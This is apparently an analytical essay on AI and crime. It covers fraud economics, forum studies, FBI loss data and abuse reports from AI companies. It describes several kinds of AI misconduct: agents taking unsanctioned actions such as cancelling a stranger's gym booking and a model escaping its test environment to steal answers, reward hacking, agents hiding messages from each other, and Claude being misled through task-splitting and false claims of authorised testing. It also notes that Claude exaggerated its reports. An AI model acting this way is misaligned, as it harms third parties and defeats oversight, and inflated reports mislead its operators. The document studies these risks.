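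There is less evidence on how far p falls as people adapt. At the German university, two generic campaigns in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and the similar email in the new trial had a click rate of 4.1%. Better awareness may explain the drop, or more staff may have been on holiday. Even if training explains all of it, a fall of less than half is far smaller than the hundredfold fall that would restore the old floor in the invented example.

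### Frauds that need a conversation

Labour is a larger part of the cost of romance fraud than of phishing, because romance fraud takes weeks of messages while phishing can succeed with one. In the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the AI partner persuaded more volunteers to install an app than the human did. Volunteers also sent the AI 70–80% of all their messages and reported more emotional trust in it. When it forgot a name or introduced itself twice, they accepted an excuse such as being forgetful that day. However, the study required them to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so it did not test whether the AI could keep people engaged through the first few messages, when most real targets drop out.

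Automation also doesn't remove all of the cost. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), which tests whether commercial models will run a fake-delivery scam on an online marketplace, notes that scammers who use AI still pay for computation in every conversation. In romance fraud, the larger expense may be the last stage, which syndicates leave to senior staff because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

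To include that expense in the formula, suppose a closer's time costs $100 for each target who gets that far, and half of those targets pay. Each victim then has to pay at least $200 to cover the closer's time, even if every earlier step is free. The savings that Francis and colleagues found from using agents would therefore bring in many new victims only if syndicates trusted an agent to close, or used a cheaper person to collect smaller sums.

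Workers who talk to victims can also have second thoughts. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to distance attackers psychologically from their victims, making some people more willing to attack. A scammer who texts a lonely widower for weeks may come to pity him, but not if software handles the conversation and the scammer never reads it.

### Spam and worms

Defenders of the continuity view can answer that software has brought enormous jumps in speed and scale before. Spam cut the cost of reaching a stranger to almost nothing. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, removed the labour of breaking into each one. Yet email providers built filters, software companies issued patches, and most people now regard spam as a nuisance. Even according to the essay on script kiddies, the latest official advice on AI-enabled attacks is what security professionals have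 recommended for decades.

Spam is an awkward example for that side because Wall's removal test counts it as a truly new offence. It became ordinary only after engineers built new defences, which providers have had to maintain ever since. By the defence test, spam was a new problem for some years and later stopped being one.

The formula also suggests why the defences worked. Spam lowered c, but everyone received much the same text, so a filter that recognised it could block millions of copies, and p fell sharply too. Worms had a similar weakness. RCR Wireless' *The age of AI warfare* describes one that made computers reboot repeatedly and attacked Microsoft's update servers. Technicians spent weeks finding the flaw and patching machines one by one, but the worm was predictable and the remedy was clear. Attacks that differ for every victim remove much of that repetition. When Czybik and colleagues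 ran their emails past the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949.

Some repetition remains. The same researchers say that sender names would have exposed their campaign once defenders noticed the pattern, and fraudsters still reuse domains and payment accounts. Filters can use language models too. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 15%, which few offices would tolerate.

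The two sides should expect different victims. If defenders cope with cheap personalisation as they did with spam, most victims will still be the kind of people offenders already found worth targeting. If they don't, small losses among people whom fraudsters used to ignore should make up a growing share of cases. Total recorded dollar losses would be a poor measure of that change, since in the invented town the number of victims grew far faster than the sum stolen.

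## The case that autonomous AI behaviour could be stranger

The autonomy view is about harm that can happen without anyone wanting it, whereas a crime still needs someone who wants it, however easy and fast it becomes. People choose both the goal and the means when they use ordinary software, but an AI agent finds its own means to the goal it is given. Those means may be ones the person who set the goal would never have chosen or thought of. An action that an agent takes without its operator's authorisation is called an unsanctioned action.

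All software sometimes does things nobody wanted, but AI agents may fail differently from ordinary software. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) write in *AIs as Modern Genies* that ordinary software usually freezes, crashes or gets stuck, while agents increasingly fail by continuing down a path nobody wanted. In one of their hypothetical examples, an insurance company tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims, and it denies them all. A crash would have left the backlog for someone to notice, but the mass denial looks like a success on the company's dashboard.

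### Meeting the wording and missing the intent

*The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules while defeating their purpose. A person might instruct an AI to search the tax code for loopholes. An AI with an innocent goal might also exploit a loophole nobody asked it to find. Schneier considers the second case more dangerous because people might never learn it had happened.

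AI researchers call the underlying problem specification gaming, or reward hacking when it arises in training. A system does well on the goal as written, but not on what the person who wrote it wanted. In a harmless example from 2018, a programmer wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture and trained an AI by rewarding it for not setting off the bumper sensors. The AI learned to drive the vacuum backwards, which didn't prevent collisions but avoided setting off the sensors, because there were none on the back.

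A rear sensor would fix the vacuum, but Schneier argues that no one can do the equivalent for every request, because people never state all the conditions on what they want. Someone sent to get coffee does not buy a plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger, even though nobody told them not to. People fill such gaps with shared context and goodwill. A programmer who tries to fill them with rules has to think of each bad solution before the system finds it.

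In 2021 Schneier admitted that most of the examples came from simulations, where programmers had specified every rule. He expected the ambiguity of real life to protect most human institutions for some time, and thought AI would find its first serious loopholes in finance, where the rules suit computers. Language models have since removed much of that protection, because an agent can take a vague request in ordinary words and act on it with real accounts. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) attribute the change to the harness, the ordinary code around a model that gives it tools and controls when it runs. They describe how the researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. It found the bug after taking several steps he had not asked for: opening browsers, writing its own screenshot tool, building a page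 to reproduce the bug and setting up a local web server to take measurements.

Schneier and Raghavan call the harmful version genie behaviour and describe two kinds. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, delivers something that fits the wording of a request but isn't what the person wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it might change the person's phone number. A golem genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague, gets the person exactly what they wanted but harms others to do it.

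*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reports a small real case of the golem kind. An agent was working for a man named Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list at his gym. It discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, and told Andrew that he had moved up to third. By the removal test this is nothing new, since the missing check was an ordinary flaw that a person could also have used to jump the queue. But the agent found the flaw itself and tried it on a stranger before telling Andrew.

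The genie comparison explains some of these failures better than others. Schneier's 2021 essay discusses Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to switch on their full emissions controls only during official tests. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier argued that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design with no concept of cheating. That was plausible in 2021, but a current language model can explain what was wrong with Volkswagen's scheme. Schneier and Raghavan also mention research in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. A missing caveat cannot explain that result. Clearer instructions should help when an agent fails to infer a limit, but they may do little when it disregards one it has been given.

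Some people doubt that an agent's failure to infer limits is strange. In *AI Isn't a Genie, It's an Intern*, a post on a networking blog, Tom treats it as an ordinary problem of supervision. He argues that the agent lacks context, so it should ask questions before it starts, and that its questions show the instructions lacked detail. Asking first would probably have saved the other gym-goer's place, but it would be less practical for a company running thousands of agents, because its staff could not answer all the questions.

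In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Schneier predicts that agents will get better at avoiding genie behaviour, as they have at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI into doing something it shouldn't. Yet he argued in his 2021 essay that there would always be hacks the programmers had not anticipated. Both can be true if agents fail less often per task but perform many more tasks. Suppose one task in a million ends in a harmful unsanctioned action and agents perform ten million tasks a day, which makes ten such actions daily. The number would stay the same if agents became ten times more reliable and people used them ten times as much.

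### When agents deal with one another

A supervisor who checks one agent's work can still miss harm that arises between agents. Campedelli argues that individually sound agents can together produce unlawful results, and that criminologists should therefore stop treating AI only as an offender's tool. Campedelli counts a system as having agency if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant direction and adapts, so the argument does not require machines to have minds.

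Price fixing can arise between algorithms without any agreement or instruction to collude. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each earns $100 a day. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it earns $160 a day until the other matches the cut, after which both earn $80. The first station gains $60 if a manager takes a day to respond, but only about 4 cents if an algorithm responds within a minute. Algorithms that learn by trial and error will therefore learn that price cuts are unprofitable, and both stations will keep their prices high. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) sets out this mechanism, and Campedelli cites evidence that pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high in this way.

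King and colleagues reviewed research on AI and crime, starting with a search of five databases in October 2017. They kept only threats that were plausible with existing technology and for which AI was essential, a condition much like Wall's removal test. They identified four general concerns, including emergence, in which an agent's behaviour is more sophisticated than its design would suggest. In a simulated market, for example, a trading agent learned to mislead other traders about demand by placing false orders, though nobody had programmed it to do so. It placed some false orders while trying out different actions, then placed more because they had made money.

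Traders call that trick spoofing, and people were doing it before the agent learned it. Price fixing is older still. These examples therefore show machines arriving at known offences without anyone intending them, which is new by the offender test but not by the removal test. The trading result came from a simulation, and King and colleagues described their main evidence for AI crime as two theoretical experiments.

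The real cases raise a different difficulty, because they happened before generative AI. Besides the petrol stations, Campedelli cites the flash crash of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a sudden $1 trillion fall in the stock market. Supporters of the continuity view can fairly say that ordinary software was already causing harm that nobody had planned. Campedelli treats such cases as a warning about agents that know more and adapt better. In one experiment, agents with different specialities got round their safeguards by dividing up a task, and together produced attack code that none could have written alone. In another, agents hid instructions to each other in natural-looking text. Investigators would have to work out which agent in such a group started the trouble, as well as why it acted as it did.

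The first of Campedelli's four questions for criminology is whether machines will simply imitate people. If they do, the record of human crime remains a good guide to their behaviour. Campedelli expects them to diverge, because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and small departures from human behaviour could accumulate over generations of models. But they would accumulate only if the training data included too little human writing, which developers can try to prevent.

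Campedelli also asks whether theories of human crime will still work for AI agents. Social learning theory holds that people learn crime from those around them and continue if it brings rewards. Agents can also copy one another and respond to rewards, but they may do so much faster and without guilt or empathy to hold them back. Campedelli expects fraud and intrusion to be the first crimes to change because neither requires a body. To police agents, Campedelli suggests using AI systems to watch other AI systems, much as security software already catches malicious programs faster than people can.

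Campedelli anticipates three objections: that agents are too limited to matter, that the problem is too distant, and that machines trained on human data will behave like humans. An incident described by Raghavan and Schneier has weakened the first two. In July 2026, an OpenAI model left its test environment and broke into another company to steal the answers to a test. The third objection is still open because people also steal test answers.

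### The Morris worm

Programmers were losing control of their software long before anyone built an AI agent. In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, began writing a worm to show how poor computer network security was. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted it to spread widely while using little computing time and escaping notice. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that other programmers would defeat it by making their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got a "yes". He also designed it to stop running whenever a computer shut down, typically every week or two.

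Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machines. If each copy got seven "yes" answers a week, the number of copies would double weekly, and routine shutdowns might keep the number down. If each got seven an hour, one copy would become more than a thousand in ten hours. The actual rates are unknown, but after Morris released the worm on 2 November, computers filled up with copies until they slowed down or crashed. He and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

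Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* estimates that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines at its height, or 5–10% of the internet at the time. Dealing with it cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. GAO (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the worm had apparently done no permanent damage, but that a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

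Existing software has already caused harm that no offender planned, so unplanned harm alone would not make autonomous AI different in kind. Morris meant his worm to get into other people's computers but not to crash them, and within hours he could not stop it.

The number of copies surprised Morris, but he had planned every way the worm could get into a computer. It could use a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up users, trusted connections between machines, or guessed passwords. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) describes how teams at Berkeley and MIT translated the worm back into readable code to find out what it could do. Once sites had patched the flaws in the two programs, the worm stopped spreading, and it was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours.

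An agent that finds a flaw has been patched can look for another one, write new code or try to persuade an employee to let it in. Its developers would not find a list of the routes it might take in the model or the harness, because it works them out as it goes. So a patch that would have stopped a worm might only lead the agent to try another route.

That makes agents different from earlier software, but less different from human intruders, who also change tactics when something fails. Defenders have dealt with adaptable opponents for decades, and they have usually been able to work out what a thief or spy would want and protect it. But a gym, for example, has no reason to expect an attack from a member's booking assistant. Defenders do have one advantage they lacked in 1988, because a company that hosts a model can cut off an agent's access to it. If someone runs an open-weight model on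 their own machines, nobody else can cut off access.

### Telling strange behaviour from an ordinary fault

Some odd behaviour by agents has ordinary causes. An agent that returns second-quarter figures when asked for the third quarter's has made a mistake, which Schneier and Raghavan do not count as genie behaviour. They also exclude prompt injection, because an outsider has tricked the agent. Sometimes the operator's instructions permitted more than the operator realised, so investigators need the exact wording. The UK AI Security Institute published the full prompt behind an incident in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. After reading it, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models seemed to have found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them.

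Investigators could also block the route an agent took and run it again with the same goal. A program with an ordinary fault would try the same step and fail. If the agent found another route in many runs, it would show an adaptability that the Morris worm lacked.

Schneier and Raghavan propose testing agents in sealed-off copies of real systems, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that cannot be completed honestly. Testers would make the same request in contexts that call for different actions, and run the same model in harnesses that allow it more or less freedom. If the agent stopped misbehaving when it had more context or fewer permissions, Tom's advice about supervision would probably be enough. Testers would score each agent on its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also have to measure whether the agent finished the job, since one that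 refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

None of this shows whether anyone would have foreseen the agents' methods. To find out, experienced security testers could list every route they expected before the agents ran. If the list included nearly all the routes the agents took, their behaviour would be unsanctioned but not strange, and the record of human intrusion would still be a good guide to it. The gym agent's trick would probably be on the list, because a missing permission check is a familiar flaw. To test Campedelli's claim, researchers would need to run each agent alone and then run them all together. The claim gains support only if the harm appears when the agents interact but not when they work alone.

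## What fraud and the criminal economy show so far

Recorded fraud is a poor test of the autonomy view, because almost every case involved a person who wanted the money, but it is a better test of the other two views. If the continuity view is right, criminals should have added AI to businesses they were already running. If cheap labour has created a different problem, beginners should be succeeding at crimes that used to take skill, and fraudsters should be reaching people they used to ignore. Chatbots have been widely available for four years, long enough to leave traces in criminals' conversations, AI companies' logs and complaints to the police.

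### What criminals tell each other

Hughes and colleagues used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic. Two researchers read about 3,200 of them, and one then read over 20,000 more.

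They compared what they found on the forums with two imagined futures, and it fell short of both. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (named after a Japanese science fiction series), the gang-in-a-box becomes common and AI agents do most of the work that criminals now hire out. In the milder one, "vibercrime", offenders use AI for code and routine administration. Skilled people get somewhat more done, beginners produce fragile tools they don't understand, and the business of crime stays much as it was.

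Beginners gained the least. In 2023 and 2024 sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, the best known being WormGPT. Forum members begged for free access and speculated about how the tools would change hacking, but the researchers found no significant evidence that any novice had learned to build a working attack with one. The self-described developers of one such product admitted, after withdrawing it, that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and said anyone could get the same result with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. From late 2024 members complained that jailbreaks for the mainstream models were hard to find and stopped working within days. Beginners also needed AI less than outsiders supposed, because ready-made scripts were easy to find and many beginners had joined the forums to socialize and did not want to learn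 from a chatbot.

Experienced programmers did save time, mostly on routine code and often in their lawful day jobs. They said a user had to know enough to notice when the model was wrong. When one forum member posted a method for using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to hide malicious code from antivirus software, another replied that work of this standard would make a security analyst's job easy. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to find a new security flaw.

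AI made more difference in trades that already produced large amounts of material for tiny returns. Search-engine fraudsters, who fill websites with junk, push them up Google's rankings and collect the advertising money, began using models to write the junk. But each site brought in less money because Google had begun to answer searches with AI summaries and many people had switched to asking chatbots. The fraudsters responded by building more sites. Some also started planting material on Reddit and YouTube in the hope that chatbots would recommend their brands. People who ran fake social media accounts used AI to make their bots look more like real users, though they still had to introduce the automated posts slowly and vary the timing by hand.

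Some romance scammers and people who pose as women selling sexual chat used AI to handle more conversations at once, or to clone a voice for customers who wanted proof. Others reported that customers had grown so suspicious of automated chat that a real woman could charge more, and a few thought they were losing victims to companion chatbots. In the six-stage model of criminal businesses, these are signs of saturation, and they support the continuity view's claim that cheap tools soon run into existing limits. They also fit the threshold view, in which criminals make more attempts and earn less from each.

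The researchers found almost no talk of agents that would run servers, manage networks of infected computers or cash out stolen money. They argue that if such agents worked, somebody on the forums would be selling them or sharing guides. That argument is persuasive for tool sellers, who need publicity, but weaker for someone who is making money with an agent and doesn't want competitors. The forums are also open to anyone, so the sample leaves out closed groups and large operations such as the scam compounds. The data stop in December 2025, a year before Francis and colleagues published their tests of romance-scam agents.

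### The vetted forums

For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) had access to some of the closed groups. Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminals online, gave them material from beginners' sites and from elite forums that vet or invite their members. An AI search for discussions of malicious AI returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025. The researchers excluded irrelevant threads, bare lists of tools, and threads about sexual images or automated crypto trading. This left 163 threads from 21 forums, with 1,661 contributors.

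Dupont and colleagues reached conclusions close to those from Cambridge, judging that AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with real expertise confined to a small core of innovators. Of the 27 criminal AI products that members discussed, only six came up more than twice, and experienced members dismissed several as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary models. Members talked most about ordinary commercial products and how to get round their safeguards. ChatGPT appeared in just over half of the 61 threads on legal tools. Some sellers offered stolen access, such as an $80 account with a Google AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month.

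Forum members saw more promise in using AI for scams than for malicious code. They discussed rehearsing a deception on a chatbot before trying it on a company, and using software to suggest persuasive replies to call-centre staff during calls with victims. One seller advertised a system that would phone bank customers in several languages and talk them into giving up their security codes. In March 2025, members of Exploit.in, one of the elite forums, asked for an AI section, and the administrators created one.

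The two studies differ on agents. Dupont and colleagues report members planning agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised, while the Cambridge researchers found hardly any such discussion. The vetted forums may be ahead, but the way the threads were chosen could also explain the difference. When Hughes and colleagues had a language model pick some of their threads, it tended to pick long, detailed discussions of AI coding and missed more common uses that turned up in their random samples. They warn that the model's sample alone would have badly misrepresented the forums. Dupont and colleagues began with an AI search and then selected by hand, so their threads are better evidence of what ambitious criminals were considering than of how many were doing it.

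Posts on criminal forums are hard to interpret because some contributors are undercover analysts playing a part, and members with a valuable method may keep it to themselves. Claims made outside the forums can also be exaggerated. Dupont and colleagues mention a report from MIT's business school that said AI was behind 80% of ransomware, a claim that experienced security professionals quickly debunked. They give more weight to early evidence from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm, that AI makes online scams larger and more profitable. However, gangs that were already large and profitable may be the first to buy AI.

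### What an AI company can see

An AI company has a record of what offenders typed, which the forum researchers lack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very probably operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, and paid a social media site to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram. There, staff and automated tools kept up the romance until a human "mentor" took over and pressed each man to pay for a series of invented tasks. The scam ended with "the kill", the scammers' term for one last large demand.

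The gang was organised much like the compounds that run these scams by hand. It had departments for finding leads and for receiving them, and people took over when serious money was at stake. AI handled the opening conversations, which had occupied most of the staff in the Myanmar compound described earlier. It also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that listed each victim with an estimate of how much he could still pay. This is an old fraud by the removal test, but without AI the gang would have needed more receptionists and many interpreters, and it might have picked another country.

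A second Cambodian operation targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms, impersonated the FBI's complaint centre and offered to recover the losses for a fee. The scammers used ChatGPT to produce fake bar association cards and lawyerly prose, but mostly to translate messages to and from their victims. OpenAI divides such schemes into making first contact (the "ping"), appealing to emotion (the "zing") and taking money (the "sting"), and traces versions of these schemes to nineteenth-century letters and telegrams. It also thinks a scam's success depends in large part on how it reaches people, however much the scammers use AI.

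These reports rely on incomplete evidence. OpenAI could read what the Klub Romantis staff pasted into ChatGPT, including a request for tax advice from a user who gave his occupation as "scammer". From such messages it estimated that the gang was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify either figure. It rarely sees bank transfers or the parts of a conversation that take place outside ChatGPT.

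It also doesn't cover what users do after they switch to another model. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Careful criminals avoid leaving such a record. On the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied, experienced members told others to assume that AI companies were watching and to remove names and confidential details from every prompt.

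Another reason for caution in using these cases to support the continuity view is that investigators find abuse partly by recognising it. Familiar crimes such as romance scams are easy to recognise, so published cases will tend to be familiar ones, and a company could probably miss an unfamiliar crime for some time. Companies also choose which cases to publish, usually ones in which they caught somebody.

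### How much a model helps a fraudster

The UK AI Security Institute directly measured how much 14 language models helped with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. In each one, the testers sent a model twelve prompts in sequence, two for each step from planning the fraud to expanding it. Some versions stated the criminal purpose, and others hid it behind an innocent one, such as preparing a talk on security.

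An AI grader scored more than 20,000 replies on two scales from 1 to 6. The first, actionability, measured how ready the material was to use. A score of 1 meant a refusal, 2 meant generic information, and 4 meant material a fraudster could use at once. The second scale compared the information with what experts expected a web search to find.

| Result | Actionability | Information |
|---|---|---|
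| Replies scoring 1 or 2, all models | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| Replies scoring 4 or more, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Replies scoring 4 or more, models with safeguards removed | 22.5% | 10.7% |

The last row covers two small open-weight models that other developers had retrained to stop them refusing. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, had the highest predicted actionability score on innocent-sounding prompts, 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, had the lowest, 1.45. So how readily a model complied mattered more than how capable it was. Disguising the purpose of the prompts raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points. The effect was largest for identity theft, where the models refused almost every openly criminal prompt.

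The result is reassuring, but the study was limited. Mai and colleagues used only basic jailbreaks, fixed their prompts in advance and tested only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. They did not run real web searches for comparison. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

A more serious limitation is that the test measured how well a model could instruct a fraudster and supply him with materials. The Cambodian gangs already knew how to run a romance scam. They needed people to write thousands of messages in a language their supervisors couldn't read, and a model can do that even if it teaches nobody anything about fraud. The low scores are evidence against the fear that chatbots will train new fraudsters, but they are weak evidence about how much labour AI saves, which the threshold view depends on.

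Forum members who wanted malicious code could privately run models that were more permissive than the commercial ones but weaker. Romance fraud doesn't require as capable a model. Francis and colleagues found that mid-sized open-weight models could already run it cheaply, so fraudsters would lose little by using them instead of the best models, which have safeguards.

### What victims report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the American public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

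The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, almost twice the overall average of $20,699. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because the mix of crimes could account for the whole difference. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. That was 71% of AI-related losses, while investment scams made up only 41% of losses overall. Investment scams are expensive with or without AI, at an average of about $118,500 per complaint.

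In the FBI's tables, "AI related" is a descriptor, like "cryptocurrency", added to a crime type such as investment fraud or extortion. According to PYMNTS, a complaint is counted if it refers to AI, so the figure depends heavily on what victims noticed. The victim of a romance scam, for example, has no way of knowing that software translated the scammer's messages.

The FBI accepts that the count may be too low, and its own figures suggest that it could be far too low. The FBI puts losses from cryptocurrency investment scams at $7.2 billion and says that organised groups in Southeast Asia commit most of these scams. If the compound insiders who told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily are at all typical, AI played some part in most of those losses. Across all investment scams, the FBI tied $632 million to AI, less than a tenth of the $7.2 billion.

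The count can also be too high. Some victims blame a deepfake when an actor or an old photograph fooled them. A victim of a fake fund that promised to trade with AI would mention AI in the complaint even if the fraudster had used none. Even a correct count would show only that AI was present. It would treat a scam run by agents from start to finish the same as one in which a worker used a chatbot to correct his spelling, although the second loss would have happened without AI.

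For Britain, Mai and colleagues cite annual losses of £106 million to romance fraud and an industry figure that identity fraud makes up 59% of reported cases. Neither figure separates out the cases that involved AI.

Total losses avoid the labelling problem, because a victim can report a loss without knowing what caused it.

| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Rise on the year before |
|---|---|---|
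| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

In percentage terms, losses grew faster in the two years before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 than in any year since. In dollars, however, the two latest rises are the largest, at more than $4 billion each. The table shows no change in the trend that readers would attribute to AI unless they already expected one. AI may still have kept losses climbing when they would otherwise have levelled off.

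Fraud also still seems to fall heavily on older people, and those with savings were a favourite target long before AI. Losses among people aged 60 and over rose by about 60% in 2025, to $7.7 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That rise was roughly two-thirds of the national increase. But someone who loses $20 to a fake shop is unlikely to tell the FBI, so these figures would miss many of the small losses that the threshold view predicts.

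The FBI categorises complaints in a way that tends to make new crimes look like old ones. It sorts them into 25 named types of crime and "Other", so a new kind of crime must be counted under the closest existing type or as "Other". Only 2% of complaints were in "Other" in 2025. A widespread and wholly unfamiliar crime would probably have raised that share, but a moderately new one could be counted as fraud or extortion for years without being noticed.

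### Whether ChatGPT set off a jump

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) looks for a break in two sets of reports at 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT became public. The first set contains 464 million internet addresses that system administrators reported to AbuseIPDB for attacks or spam from January 2022 to October 2023. The second contains 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams that Chainabuse collected from January 2021 to October 2023.

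Their method, interrupted time series analysis, fits one trend line before the date and another after it:

weekly reports = a + b × (weeks since the start) + c × (0 before the release, 1 after) + d × (weeks since the release)

The number c is the sudden jump at the release, and d is the change in slope afterwards. For malicious internet addresses, c was 1.12 million a week. The earlier trend would have reached about 4.6 million a week by then, so the jump was roughly 24%. For crypto scams, c was 722 reports a week against a trend of about 950, a jump of about three-quarters. Reports of crypto scams then rose faster than before, while reports of malicious addresses levelled off.

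Luu and Samuel still found both jumps when they used a second statistical model, which for crypto scams also accounted for the price of bitcoin. The size of the crypto jump became very uncertain, with a plausible range from 58 to 1,342 reports a week, and the faster growth afterwards was no longer distinguishable from chance.

The pattern does not show that ChatGPT caused the jumps. Luu and Samuel note that a control series, a comparable set of figures that ChatGPT should not have affected, would help rule out other explanations, but they did not use one. Other changes around the end of 2022 could have produced the same result. FTX, then one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. That gave swindlers many anxious people to approach with false offers of help, an effect that adding the bitcoin price to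 the model would only partly capture. More people may also have started using the two reporting sites, which would raise the number of reports even if crime did not rise.

The model also allows for only one break, on a date the researchers chose, so much of a surge in reports in September 2022 or February 2023 could still have shown up as a jump on 30 November. Repeating the analysis with other break dates would show whether the release date stands out.

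The speed of the jump is also hard to believe. In its first weeks ChatGPT could write text and code but could not act on the internet. It could have raised the number of attacking addresses by a quarter almost at once only if a great many offenders had built new attacks with it and launched them within days. In the forum posts that Hughes and colleagues read from the following months, people asked for free access and argued about whether the tools worked. Luu and Samuel themselves advise caution about cause and effect, and their paper is better read as a record of two rises that roughly coincided with ChatGPT's release.

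A stronger test would compare countries where AI should have affected fraud differently. Clumsy grammar was probably an especially useful warning in languages that few foreign fraudsters can write, such as Finnish or Hungarian. If cheap translation matters as much as the Cambodian cases suggest, fraud losses should have risen faster since 2022 in Finland and Hungary than in English-speaking countries. Losses from frauds that need no conversation, such as copying payment cards at a cash machine, should show no such difference.

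## Whether automating the intruder changes the crime

The criminal forums contained little evidence of AI agents carrying out attacks, but AI companies have recorded cases that did not appear there. In these cases, a criminal or a government ordered a break-in and an AI agent carried out most of it. Break-ins that nobody ordered, such as the OpenAI model's theft of test answers, raise different questions about intent.

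### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations and extort money from them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions that set out preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

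Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through the networks, and selected which files to copy. It then analysed each victim's finances to set a ransom and wrote notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files but did not lock victims out of them. Basing a demand on a victim's finances used to require someone who could interpret financial records, so this is another case of AI making tailored attacks easier.

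A Chinese state-sponsored group delegated more of the work to Claude in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. People chose the targets and built a framework that ran many copies of Claude. They told the model they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The framework also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, which exploited the model's lack of context, a weakness Narayanan and Kapoor had described.

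Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If an hour of Claude's work needs ten minutes of review, one person can keep six or seven break-ins going at once.

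The review was necessary because Claude's reports were often exaggerated. They included passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The 80–90% figure also measures activity, and the remaining 10–20% included choosing whom to spy on and what to steal.

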